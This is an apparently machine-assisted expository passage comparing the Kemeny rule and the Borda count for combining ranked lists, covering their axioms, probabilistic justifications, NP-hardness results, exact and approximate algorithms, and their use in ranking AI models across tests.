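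The squared rule has an axiomatic basis much like the Kemeny rule's. Lederer and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, consistency for rankings, continuity and the proportional division between two lists. This last axiom replaces Young and Levenglick's Condorcet property.

With more than two lists, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose one list has a share α of the weight and there are D pairs of options. The weighted sum of squared distances is at most (1 − α)D² for that list itself and at least αd² for a ranking at distance d from it. The squared rule's result therefore can't be further from the list than D times the square root of (1 − α)/α. For a list with 80 percent of the weight, this is half of all pairs. The bound is loose, and for large shares the worst cases computed for six options are closer to the list than it requires. But in those computations the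 result can also be the exact reverse of a list with about 17 percent of the weight.

In simulations with eight options and 50 lists, Lederer and colleagues took groups of lists of each size and measured the average distance from the result to the least satisfied group. The squared rule usually gave shorter distances for groups of less than about 80 percent of the lists, and the Kemeny rule gave slightly shorter ones for larger groups. The two rules gave very similar results when the lists were spread evenly around a common centre, so the choice between them matters most when the lists fall into opposing camps.

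The squared rule makes influence proportional but can override a majority. From the three XYZ and two YZX lists, it returns YXZ, as the Borda count does, although three of the five lists rank X above Y. If Z withdraws, X wins. A weaker copy of Y can therefore change the winner even without a cycle, and the squared rule loses local independence.

The squared rule also needs the complete lists, because the pairwise tallies don't determine its result. The lists ABC and CBA split evenly on every pair, and so do ACB and BCA. The Kemeny rule ties all six rankings in both cases. The squared rule excludes ABC and CBA in the first case, and ACB and BCA in the second. People who compare AI models' answers two at a time produce pairwise tallies but not complete lists, so the squared rule can't use their judgments directly.

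The squared rule also fails a weak safeguard against insincere lists that the Kemeny rule passes, and it is hard to compute even with four lists. Squaring doesn't prevent sudden jumps either. In the example of four ABC, four CAB and two BCA lists, ABC and CAB tie again with totals of 24, while ACB has 26. Changing one list in a thousand would still move C from last place to first.

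## Why the two methods disagree

The running example contains five lists each of ABC, BCA and CAB, which form a three-way cycle, plus one more ABC and three BAC. In the 15 cyclic lists, each option comes first, second and last five times, so each gets 15 Borda points. The Borda order therefore depends only on the other four lists. They give B 7 points, A 5 and C 0, so the order is BAC.

The 15 lists in the cycle affect the Kemeny result. In these lists, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 10 to 5. The ranking ABC contradicts one of these majorities and BAC contradicts two, so ABC has 20 disagreements with the 15 lists and BAC has 25. The other four lists have 3 disagreements with ABC and 1 with BAC, so ABC still has the lower total, 23 to 26.

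Suppose we add the cycle ABC, BCA and CAB to those four lists, one full set at a time. B is the Condorcet winner at first, beating A by 3 to 1. After two sets, A and B are tied. After three, A beats both B and C by 7 to 6 and is the Condorcet winner, although every set treats the three options alike. The Borda order stays BAC.

The two methods can disagree even when there is no majority cycle. Saari and Merlin split the margins of any profile into two parts. In one part, the margins add up, so that A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. With three options, the other part is a cycle with the same margin on each pair. In the running example, the cycle contributes 13/3 to each margin, and without it B leads A, as in the proof of Young's theorem about the Borda count. With three XYZ lists and two YZX lists, X is the Condorcet winner, so the Kemeny rule ranks X first.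 But the margins still contain a cycle of 5/3, and without it Y leads X by 2/3, so the Borda count ranks Y first.

The Borda count finds the margins closest to the real ones, in squared distance, that add up, so that A's margin over C equals A's over B plus B's over C. Here that means changing all three margins by 13/3. The Kemeny rule only has to overrule C's margin of 1 over A.

### Should a cycle cancel?

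Saari has long argued that a cycle of rankings, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, should cancel out because each option stands in each place exactly once. The philosopher Risse (2005) sets out the argument in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* in order to reject it. If 45 people support Sally and 40 support Bill, we can pair off 40 supporters of each and let the remaining five decide. Saari extends this idea to rankings, so that opposite lists such as ABC and CBA should cancel, and so should cycles. Both methods cancel opposite lists, but only the Borda count cancels the cycle.

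Saari also argues that pairwise tallies discard the information that every voter has a coherent ranking. The lists ABC, BCA and CAB give a 2 to 1 majority on each pair. So do ABC, CBA and a third voter with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If circular preferences are allowed, five combinations of three voters produce these tallies, four of which include a circular voter. Saari and Merlin therefore object that the Kemeny rule responds to a cycle as if some of the votes came from irrational voters who don't exist. They concede that the rule handles withdrawals remarkably well, but don't think this makes up for the flaw. Saari (1999) calls the Condorcet winner "seriously flawed" as a standard.

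Lahaie and Shah explain the difference geometrically in *Neutrality and Geometry of Mean Voting*. Each ranking is a point in space, and the method returns the ranking nearest to the average of the input rankings. For the Borda count with three options, the six possible rankings are the corners of a regular hexagon. ABC, BCA and CAB are alternate corners, so their average is the centre and together they favour no ranking.

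The Kemeny rule can be represented on a cube with one axis for each pair of candidates. Six of the eight corners are rankings, and the other two are the circular preferences. The average of ABC, BCA and CAB lies a third of the way from the centre to one of those two corners. In the running example, the average is closer to that corner than to any ranking, and the closest ranking is ABC.

Risse's main reply is that whether a cycle is neutral depends on what one counts. Removing ABC and CBA takes one vote from each side of every pair, whereas removing ABC, BCA and CAB takes two votes from one side and one from the other. Someone who wants to find the order with the most pairwise support therefore has no reason to accept the cycle as neutral. Each option appears once in each place in the cycle, but that matters only to someone who already wants to rank options by their positions in the lists,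 as the Borda count does. Risse concludes that both methods are reasonable and that no neutral way of looking at the votes favours either.

He also rejects the argument about circular voters. If the voters submitted rankings, he argues, we know that none of them is circular, and if some are circular, the Borda count is undefined and so can't be the better method. The second claim is too strong, because Nitzan and Rubinstein showed that counting pairwise wins extends the Borda count to circular lists. But Saari's objection also applies to the Borda count, because Borda scores depend only on the pairwise tallies too. The Borda count returns a three-way tie for both the cycle and the group with a circular voter, so it can't distinguish them either.

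Saari's example of a growing school shows how hard it is to settle the matter by appealing to what voters want. Of 800 voters, 150 want larger classes, no teacher raises and no new teachers; 300 want larger classes and raises; and 350 want to hire more teachers and keep classes small. In separate votes, raises lose 500 to 300 and larger classes win 450 to 350, so the 150 get everything they want.

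Risse answers that majority comparison should apply to complete plans, and he invents second and third choices for the voters. The plan with raises then beats the plan with new teachers by 410 to 390, and both beat the plan with neither. He hopes Saari would accept this result. But on the same rankings, the Borda count puts new teachers first with 940 points, against 850 for raises and 610 for neither.

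Cancelling cycles also explains why Borda orders change when an option withdraws. If C leaves the running example, the 15 cyclic lists no longer cancel out. They favour A over B by 10 to 5, which outweighs B's lead of 3 to 1 in the other four lists. Saari and Merlin conclude that the Borda order of all the options deserves more trust than the order of any subset. A majoritarian can reply that 10 of the 15 voters preferred A to B all along, and that C's presence is a strange reason to treat them as evenly divided.

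Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) reports a recent swing towards the Borda count and cites Saari's work in support.

### How far apart the results can be

Saari and Merlin prove that the Borda count always ranks the Kemeny winner above the option that the Kemeny ranking puts last. Moving an option from first place to last reverses all its pairs, so the total distance rises by the option's sum of margins. In the running example, moving A to the end of ABC gives BCA and raises the total from 23 to 25, because A's sum of margins is 2. If there is only one Kemeny ranking, moving its winner to last place must raise the total, so the winner's sum of margins is positive and its Borda score is above average. By the same argument, the last option's score is below average. In the example, A has 20 points and C has 15, and the average is 19.

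Saari and Merlin also state the converse, that the Kemeny rule always ranks the Borda winner above the Borda loser. In the running example, the Kemeny ranking ABC puts the Borda winner, B, above the Borda loser, C. The claim holds in general for three options, so without ties the two rankings of three options differ by at most one swap of adjacent options.

But with more options, the converse can fail. Suppose five lists are PQRSTU and four are SUTQPR. The Kemeny ranking is PQRSTU because more than half the lists have that order. The Borda scores are 30 for S, 29 for P, 28 for Q, 17 for T, 16 for U and 15 for R. The Borda count puts S first and R last, but the Kemeny ranking has R directly above S. Five lists put R one place ahead of S, while four put S first and R last.

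Other positional rules don't guarantee even that the Kemeny winner ranks above the Kemeny loser. In Saari's example of the nine drinkers, the Kemeny ranking is wine, beer, water, but plurality ranks wine last.

### The most probable order

If there is a correct order, probability offers another way to compare the methods. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the 57 pairwise verdicts in the 19 lists are independent, and each is right with probability p, above one half. If ABC is the correct order, 34 verdicts are right and 23 are wrong, and the probability of getting these verdicts is p³⁴(1 − p)²³. If BCA is correct, 32 are right and 25 are wrong, and the probability is p³²(1 − p)²⁵.

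If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, ABC is (p/(1 − p))² times as probable as BCA, or 2.25 times at p = 0.6. That is weak evidence for putting A first, since BCA puts A last. At the same p, ABC is 3.375 times as probable as BAC, the Borda order.

However, independent verdicts can be circular. With three options, this would happen to a share p(1 − p) of judges, or 24 percent at p = 0.6. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes the usual remedy, which is to redraw a judge's verdicts whenever they are circular. The result is equivalent to the Mallows model, a standard model of ranked data in which the probability of a list is proportional to ((1 − p)/p)^d, where d is its Kendall tau distance from the correct order. At p = 0.6, each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by 2/3.

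The factor that makes these probabilities add up to 1 is the same whichever order is correct, so the product of all the lists' probabilities is proportional to ((1 − p)/p)^D, where D is the total distance. Since (1 − p)/p is less than 1, the order with the smallest total distance is the most probable, and this is the Kemeny ranking. Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues (2012) point out in *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* that this ranking can be found without knowing p, which determines how widely the lists scatter.

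The judges need to be equally reliable. When they are not, *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) recommends weighting each judge by the logarithm of the odds of being right, which gives at least approximately the most probable order. A judge who is right 80 percent of the time then counts about 3.4 times as much as one who is right 60 percent.

### The option most likely to be best

The most probable order need not begin with the option most likely to be best, because an option's chance of being best is the total probability of all the orders that put it first. A comes first in ABC and ACB, and B comes first in BAC and BCA.

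| p | ABC is the correct order | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.001 |

A and B are equally likely to be best when p is about 0.56. When p is higher, A is the better choice. When p is lower, B, the Borda winner, is the better choice, even though ABC is still the most probable order.

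Young proved in 1988 that when p is close enough to one half, the option most likely to be best is always the Borda winner. This is because, when judges are barely better than guessing, the probability of an order rises almost in proportion to its support, the number of verdicts that agree with it. The two orders that start with B have supports of 31 and 32, a total of 63, compared with 59 for the orders that start with A and 49 for those that start with C. Each total is twice the option's Borda score plus the 19 verdicts on the other two options, so the totals rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores. When p is close to 1, the single most probable order is more probable than all the others combined, so its first option, the Kemeny winner, is most likely to be best.

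The more lists there are, the closer p must be to one half. With 190 lists in the same proportions as the running example, the switch from B to A comes at about 0.506 instead of 0.56. The Borda count's advantage in picking the best option is therefore largest when the lists are few and unreliable.

### When distant pairs are easier to judge

In Condorcet's model, judges are as likely to confuse the best option with the worst as with the second best. *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation* (Truchon, 2006) instead lets the probability p of a correct verdict rise with the distance between the two options in the correct ranking. If the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are proportional to that distance, the most probable ranking is the Borda ranking.

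With three options, a verdict on the pair in first and last place then counts twice. ABC scores 11 for A over B, 14 for B over C and twice 9 for A over C, for a total of 43. BAC scores 8 for B over A, 9 for A over C and twice 14 for B over C, for a total of 45, the highest of the six orders. If judges are right 60 percent of the time about options next to each other in the true order, BAC is 2.25 times as probable as ABC. Under Condorcet's model, ABC was 3.375 times as probable as BAC.

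BAC becomes more probable when a verdict on the distant pair carries more than 1.6 times as much evidence, in log-odds, as a verdict on neighbours. If judges give independent verdicts and are right about neighbours 60 percent of the time, they only need to be right about the distant pair more than about 66 percent of the time. Nineteen lists are too few to measure the difference between 60 and 66 percent.

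Under the Mallows model, if A and B are neighbours in the correct order, a list that puts them five places apart is no more likely to have them the right way round than one that puts them side by side. Swapping A and B in any list changes the number of wrongly ordered pairs by exactly one, because any option between them is on the wrong side of exactly one of them both before and after the swap. The Borda count gives the list with the wider gap five times the weight, which under this model adds only noise. Maskin argues that the options ranked between A and B reveal how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. Whether the gap contains information is a factual question about the judges, and the two models differ on it.

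### How many lists are enough

According to *Who is in Your Top Three* (2019), Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah proved in 2013 that, under the Mallows model, the number of lists needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options for a class of rules that includes the Kemeny rule. The class excludes positional rules.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. If every pairwise majority is right, the Kemeny ranking is the correct order. Each list orders any given pair correctly with probability at least p, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on chance deviations, the majority of n lists is wrong about that pair with probability at most e^(−2n(p − ½)²). Multiplying this by the number of pairs gives an upper limit on the chance that any pair is wrong. At p = 0.6, 341 lists are enough to get all 45 pairs of ten options right with 95 percent probability. For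 100 options, which form 4,950 pairs, 576 lists are enough.

These numbers are upper limits, and fewer lists are often enough. But they are far above the nine judges on a skating panel or the dozen tests in a typical comparison of AI models. Even at p = 0.9, the calculation gives 22 lists for ten options.

Some positional rules need far more lists to recover the whole order. *Who is in Your Top Three* reports that if each list gives one point to each of its top K options, with K fixed, the number of lists needed grows exponentially with the number of options. This is because the weakest options almost never reach the top K, so nearly every list gives no information about their order.

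If K is instead drawn at random for each list, a polynomial number of lists is enough. When K is equally likely to be any number from 1 to one less than the number of options, an option's expected points are proportional to its Borda points. The Borda count awards those points in full instead of sampling them, so it should need no more lists than the random version.

### Tests that measure different things

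All these results assume a single correct order from which the lists differ only by error. This assumption often fails in tests of AI models, as in the comparison of GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 on accuracy, speed and brevity. Each of the three lists correctly ranks the models on its own measure, but under Condorcet's model at least two of them must contain errors, and the three orders are equally probable.

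Adding tests makes this worse. Suppose an organiser measures speed five times, with the same result each time, and accuracy once. The speed order then disagrees with the six lists on 2 pairs in total, and the accuracy order disagrees on 10. At p = 0.6, the probability model makes the speed order 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as probable as the accuracy order, only because the organiser repeated the speed test. The Borda count has the same weakness and would also put the fastest model first, but it doesn't produce a probability that makes the result look like a discovery.

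The lists can sometimes show that the model is wrong. If ABC were the correct order and p were 0.6, the Mallows model would produce ACB or CBA about 27 percent of the time. Neither order appears among the 19 lists of the running example, and under the model the chance of that is roughly 1 in 400. The lists look more like the rankings of separate groups with different preferences than noisy copies of one order.

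Meilă and colleagues note that when rankings scatter around several centres, there is no consensus, and finding the best-fitting order may also take too long. A Kemeny ranking still exists in such cases, but it does not estimate anything.

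## Computing a Kemeny ranking

With three options, we can find the Kemeny ranking by comparing six totals. With 20 options, there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 77 years. Adding one more option would make the search take 21 times as long. The Borda count needs only one pass through the lists.

The majority contests can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option it beats, labeled with the margin. Finding a Kemeny ranking then means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal leaves no cycles. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem.

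Conversely, we can turn any diagram of arrows into a profile whose Kemeny rankings solve the arrow problem. Each arrow becomes two lists that together give one option a margin of 2 over the other and leave every other pair tied.

### Hardness results from 1989 to 2026

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Computer scientists have found no fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most believe none exists.

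John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. This can be proved from the link to the feedback arc set problem, which is also NP-hard, but that link alone produces profiles with very many lists. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with four lists, and with any larger even number. Therese Biedl and colleagues corrected a small error in the proof in 2009. A later explanation of the four-list result is that putting an extra option in the middle of every arrow leaves the number of arrows to reverse unchanged, and four lists can always produce the resulting diagram.

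One or two lists are easy, because any input list is then a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues left open the case of three.

In 2005 Edith Hemaspaandra and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a given option comes first in some Kemeny ranking, which appears to be harder still. You can prove that some ranking has a total distance of at most 23 by showing that ranking, but proving that an option comes first in a Kemeny ranking also requires showing that no ranking has a smaller total. They showed that this problem is as hard as any that a computer could solve quickly if it could send a batch of questions to a solver for NP problems.

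An odd number of lists is harder to analyse because it allows no ties, so every pair of options has an arrow. It was unknown from 1992 until 2006 whether the arrow problem stays NP-hard in that case. Noga Alon then proved that it does, building on a randomised proof from 2005. Vincent Conitzer later found a simpler proof, and in 2019 Georg Bachmeier and colleagues adapted it to profiles of seven lists. Adding a list and its reverse changes no margin, so hardness for seven lists implies hardness for every larger odd number. This left only three and five lists unresolved.

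Peters settled both cases in July 2026 by proving the problem NP-hard for three lists, 25 years after Dwork and colleagues raised the question. OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof's central construction. Peters had been asking AI models about five lists for some time with little success. He then gave this model the papers by Bachmeier and Conitzer, with a warning not to reuse Conitzer's construction, and it solved the case of five lists after working alone for about 6 hours and 45 minutes. It solved the case of three lists in roughly another four hours, starting from that result and some notes by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Peters simplified the construction with help from both models and wrote the paper. He also used Claude models to formalise the construction's correctness in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

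The construction translates another NP-hard problem, that of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many lines as possible run between the sides. Each point becomes six blocks of options, A to F. Earlier blocks beat later ones, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Of the 720 orders of the six blocks, exactly two contradict only three of these majorities, ABCDEF and DAEBFC. These two orders represent the two sides where the point can go. Each line adds two more options, which can be placed with less disagreement when the line's endpoints are on different sides. The ranking with the least disagreement therefore gives the best division.

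Péter Madarasi proved the same result independently, also in July 2026. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) shows that the problem stays NP-hard even if the three lists split 2 to 1 on every pair of options. It also proves that deciding the winner is as hard with three lists as in general, and that checking whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking is hard.

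Madarasi also determines exactly how much agreement makes the problem easy. If more than two thirds of the lists agree on each pair, the majorities cannot form a cycle, and the majority order is the only Kemeny ranking. This is because any one list can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle of three, so their shares of the lists add up to at most 2, and at least one share is two thirds or less. If the guaranteed agreement is two thirds or less, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of lists from three up.

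### What this means for a dozen options or a hundred

These theorems describe how the work grows in the worst case as the number of options increases without limit. They give no information about the time needed for 12 options, or for 100 options on which the lists mostly agree. The profiles in the proofs are also nothing like real ones. In Peters's construction, the smallest allowed network with any lines has seven points, and it becomes three lists of about 172 million options. He chose such large blocks to simplify the argument, not because the problem only becomes hard at that size.

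The theorems rule out a method that is both fast and correct for every profile, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. Exact methods always find a Kemeny ranking but can take far too long on some profiles. Approximate methods are always fast but can return a ranking whose total distance is larger than the minimum.

### Splitting the problem first

An exact calculation usually begins by making the problem smaller. The extended Condorcet criterion often splits the options into groups that can be ranked separately. In 2023, Akbari and Escobedo published a fast way to find the finest such split. Their method sorts the options by how many others each one beats by majority, groups those with equal counts, and merges neighbouring groups until every option beats all the options in lower groups.

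However, one large cycle can keep nearly all the options in a single group. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) therefore also gives a way to settle individual pairs. In the running example, A beats B by 3 and C beats A by 1. Moving A to the top of the ranking BCA gains 3 from the pair A and B but loses 1 from the pair A and C. The net gain is 2, so BCA cannot be a Kemeny ranking. The general rule applies to any pair in which A beats B, and it covers every option that might stand between them if B were ranked above A. Over these options, it adds up the most that could be lost by moving A up past B, by moving B down past A, or by any weighted average of the two moves. If A's margin over B is larger than this loss, A ranks above B in every Kemeny ranking.

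The rule also puts B above C, because the margin is 9 and the possible loss is only 1. Together the two results give the ranking ABC, so there is no need to calculate any totals. This ranking puts A above C, although a majority prefers C to A. An older version of the rule, which always weights the two repairs equally, fails to put A above B because the average loss is 5 and the margin is only 3.

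Settling the order of one pair often helps to settle others, because fewer options can then be ranked between the options in another pair. In an example with eight options and four lists, the extended Condorcet criterion separates only the last option, leaving 5,040 possible orders for the other seven. The pair rule divides those seven into groups of four, two and one, leaving 48 possible orders.

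### A recursion over subsets

Meilă and colleagues observe that if we build a ranking from the top down, the number of disagreements with the input rankings that each new option adds depends only on which options are already above it, not on their order. We therefore need to store only the order with the fewest disagreements for each set of options that could fill the top places.

Let N(y, x) be the number of lists that place y above x, and let f(S) be the smallest cost of putting the options in S at the top. The cost of an option is the number of times that lists place an option outside S above it. Then f is 0 for the empty set, and

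f(S) = the minimum, over each x in S, of f(S without x) + the sum of N(y, x) over all y outside S.

Here x is the last option placed in S. When S contains all the options, f(S) is the total distance of a Kemeny ranking. In the running example, placing A first adds 8 + 10 = 18 to the total distance, because eight lists place B above A and ten place C above A.

| Options at the top | Cheapest order | Cost so far |
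|---|---|---|
| A | A | 18 |
| B | B | 16 |
| C | C | 23 |
| A and B | AB | 23 |
| A and C | CA | 31 |
| B and C | BC | 25 |
| All three | ABC | 23 |

Putting B first adds the fewest disagreements. The number an option adds by going first is 38 minus its Borda score, so the Borda winner always adds the fewest. But a method that fixed B in first place would end with BCA and a total of 25 disagreements. The recursion keeps all three possible first choices until it can compare complete orders.

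With 20 options there are about a million subsets, which a laptop can handle easily. With 30 there are about a billion, and storing them becomes the main difficulty. With 100 options the number of subsets has 31 digits.

If the lists resemble each other, most subsets can be ignored, because an option's place in a Kemeny ranking is never further from its average place than the average Kendall tau distance between two of the lists. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) tests methods that use such limits on random and real data. *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (Lv, 2014) applies this limit to sets of five rankings of 40 universities. The method found exact solutions, and it performed comparably to the Borda count and a heuristic as long as the average distance was not too large.

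Branch and bound also builds rankings from the top, but for each unfinished ranking it adds the cost so far to a lower limit on the remaining cost. If the sum exceeds the total cost of a complete ranking already found, it abandons every ranking with that beginning. When the input rankings agree strongly, Meilă and colleagues' version may examine as few as 1,274 unfinished rankings for 50 options. Without agreement, the search can end up checking every order. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* reports that an earlier branch-and-bound method by Edward Emond and David Mason, which allows ties, is practical up to about 20 options.

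### The integer program

For larger problems, the usual exact method hands the work to general-purpose optimisation software. Each ordered pair of options gets a variable x(a, b), which is 1 if a ranks above b and 0 otherwise. The software then minimises the sum of N(b, a) · x(a, b) over all ordered pairs, subject to two kinds of constraint:

- x(a, b) + x(b, a) = 1 for every pair, so that one option ranks above the other;
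- x(a, b) + x(b, c) + x(c, a) ≥ 1 for every three options, in both directions round the cycle.

If the second sum were 0, b would rank above a, c above b and a above c, which is a cycle. Forbidding cycles of three also rules out all longer ones. For example, in a cycle from A to B to C to D and back to A, either A or C must rank above the other. If C is above A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A is above C, then A, C and D form one.

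In the running example, following every majority would give 22 pairwise disagreements with the input rankings but violate one constraint. Putting A above C satisfies the constraint with the fewest added disagreements, which gives the ranking ABC and a total of 23.

For n options, there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/3 three-cycle constraints, which is 2,280 for 20 options and 323,400 for 100. Lederer and colleagues describe the program as reasonably efficient in practice. But *Implementing Recommendation Algorithms in a Large-Scale Biomedical Science Knowledge Base* (2017) found the constraints too computationally demanding at its scale, even after allowing the variables to take fractional values, which normally makes such programs much easier to solve.

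Phung and Hamel fix the pairs they have already settled in the program, which leaves fewer variables. They aim to solve problems with up to a thousand options. They warn that commercial software rounds numbers as it calculates, so on difficult profiles it sometimes returns a ranking slightly worse than the best. Their own pair rule uses only whole numbers.

A single run of the program finds one Kemeny ranking but does not show whether others tie with it. For a published table, it is therefore worth rerunning the program with a different option fixed in first place and comparing the totals. In the running example, the best total is 23 with A first, 25 with B first and 31 with C first.

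### Approximations and their guarantees

A method is within a factor of 2 if its ranking's total distance to the input lists is never more than twice that of a Kemeny ranking. Even choosing one of the input lists at random achieves this on average, because the distance between two lists is at most the sum of their distances to a Kemeny ranking. Averaged over all choices of list, the total distance is therefore at most twice the Kemeny total.

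The footrule gives the same factor without relying on chance. It measures the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each option moves. This distance is at least the Kendall tau distance and at most twice it, so the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance has a total Kendall tau distance at most twice the minimum. That ranking can be found by matching options to places. In the running example, putting B first adds 16 to the total, because B is one place lower in six lists and two places lower in five. The matching with the smallest total is BAC, at 42, compared with 46 for ABC.

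*Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (Alimi, Mehrabiun and Zarei, 2025) covers the case where new lists keep arriving and repeating the matching each time would be slow. Its method splits the options into an upper and a lower half by how often they appear in the top half of the lists, then splits each half in the same way. The time for an update does not depend on how many lists have already arrived.

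Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved in 2010 that the Borda order's average distance to the lists is at most 5 times the Kemeny ranking's. The proof compares each option's place in the Kemeny ranking with its average place in the lists. These differences add up to at most twice the Kemeny ranking's average distance to a list. The Borda order's differences add up to no more than the Kemeny ranking's, because no order is closer to the average places. The footrule distance between the two orders is therefore at most four times the Kemeny ranking's average distance, and replacing the Kemeny ranking with the Borda order adds at most that much to the average distance.

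The Borda order is often much closer than that, but copies of a weaker item can push its total distance towards twice that of the Kemeny ranking. Suppose nine lists rank X above ten copies of Y, a tenth list ranks X last, and every list has the copies in the same order. The Kemeny ranking puts X first and has a total distance of 10. The Borda count gives the best copy 91 points and X 90, so it puts that copy above X, and its order has a total distance of 18.

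Pivot methods are modeled on quicksort. They pick an option at random, place the options that beat it above it and the rest below, and repeat this within each group. In the running example, picking A gives CAB, picking B gives ABC and picking C gives BCA.

| Method | Result in the running example | Total distance | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny rule | ABC | 23 | 1 |
| Footrule | BAC | 26 | 2 |
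| Borda count | BAC | 26 | 5 |
| Random input list | One of the four in the profile | 26.1 on average | 2 on average |
| Random pivot | ABC, BCA or CAB | 26.3 on average | 2 on average |

Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman improved on these guarantees. They showed that taking the better of a randomly chosen input ranking and a ranking built by random pivoting gives a total disagreement within a factor of 11/7 of the minimum on average. Solving the integer program with fractional values allowed, then using the solution to guide the pivoting, lowers the factor to 4/3. Anke van Zuylen and David Williamson later gave a method without randomness that achieves 8/5.

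In theory, the factor can be as close to 1 as anyone likes. In 2007, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which provides a polynomial-time method that stays within any chosen error above zero, such as 1 percent. The scheme is an important theoretical result but far too slow to use.

A ranking with a small approximation factor can still differ greatly from the Kemeny ranking. In the running example, BCA's total is within 9 percent of the Kemeny total, but BCA puts the Kemeny winner last. Lederer and colleagues make a related objection about the squared Kemeny rule. The ordinary Kemeny ranking is within a factor of 2 of the best squared total, yet the ordinary and squared Kemeny rankings can disagree on every pair but one.

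### When some pairs are fixed in advance

Sometimes part of the order is known for certain. For example, a laboratory may have old, noisy rankings of genes or proteins and later learn that one step in a biological pathway must come before another. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) gives approximations with guarantees for Kemeny rankings that must respect such known orderings.

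The simplest of them sorts the options by the number of majorities they win, much as Llull did. When a pair's order is fixed, the required option gets the win regardless of the lists. If B must rank above A in the running example, B has two wins, C has one and A has none, which gives BCA, the best order that meets the requirement. For any profile of lists, the method's total is within a factor of 4 of the total for the best allowed order. With no pairs fixed, the method simply counts majorities. It then has the same guarantee and always puts a Condorcet winner first. Phung and Hamel report that counting majorities tends to give lower totals than the Borda order.

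With several fixed pairs, though, sorting by wins can produce an order that breaks one of them. Two other methods avoid this. Both first solve the integer program with fractional values allowed. Sorting the options by the sum of their values gives a ranking within a factor of 4 of the optimum, and rounding the values to 0 or 1 before adding them gives one within a factor of 8. Both methods keep fixed pairs in order because, if a must rank above b, the three-cycle constraints force a's value against every other option to be at least as high as b's. Since a also has a value of 1 against b, its sum is higher.

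### What happened in computational comparisons

Davenport and Kalagnanam tested a greedy heuristic and an exact branch-and-bound procedure in an early study, *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation*. The broadest comparison is *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking* by Ali and Meila (2011), who ran 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms and recorded the running time and the quality of the result. One set of profiles came from 37 web searches on four search engines, with 275 to 348 results to rank in each. Another came from 16 runs of women's giant slalom by 59 skiers. The rest were artificial, with 10 or 50 options and 100 or 5,000 lists.

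Ali and Meila found three regimes, strong consensus, weak consensus and no consensus, and no method was best in all three. In the regime they considered most interesting, the strongest methods were the integer program, an approximate version of branch and bound, and local search, which moves one option at a time to a better place until no move helps. Ali and Meila acknowledge that the timings somewhat favour the integer program, because it ran on highly optimised commercial software and most of the others were written in Java. The web searches are also an odd test. Each engine supplied only its first 100 results, and Ali and Meila added the other engines' results below them in random order, so about two thirds of each list was noise.

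Later work has concentrated on making the problem smaller before solving it. In *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*, Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier used such reductions to find exact Kemeny rankings for real web search and sports profiles with more than 100 options.

Phung and Hamel's 2026 experiments show how much the number of lists matters. For each number of lists, they generated 100 profiles of 50 options from the Mallows model. They settled the order of as many pairs as they could, then split the options into groups. They solved groups of up to 16 options exactly and used approximate divisions or random orders for larger ones. The table gives averages, except for the count of exact solutions.

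| Lists | Pairs settled | Largest group, extended Condorcet criterion alone | Largest group, with settled pairs | Profiles solved exactly | Excess over the Kemeny total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.1% | 49.7 | 32.9 | 41 of 100 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 47.0 | 45.0 | 26 of 100 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 49.2 | 20.5 | 77 of 100 | 0.24% |
| 15 | 95.8% | 35.0 | 16.9 | 83 of 100 | 0.08% |
| 20 | 97.8% | 40.9 | 10.4 | 100 of 100 | 0 |

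The extended Condorcet criterion alone barely divides these profiles. It does worst when the number of lists is even, probably because a single tie between two groups prevents a split. Settling pairs helps much more, except with five lists, and even there the average excess is only 1.5 percent, far below the guaranteed bounds. However, all these lists scatter around one correct order, so the results are less informative about profiles that mix several opposed orders, where fewer pairs may be easy to settle.

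## From scores to lists: near-ties, missing results and repeated tests

Both methods combine ranked lists, but most tests produce scores, so someone has to turn the scores into lists first. Suppose model X beats model Y by 0.1 points on each of three tests and loses to it by 20 points on each of two. X ranks higher on three of the five lists, so both methods put X first, although Y's average score is 7.94 points higher.

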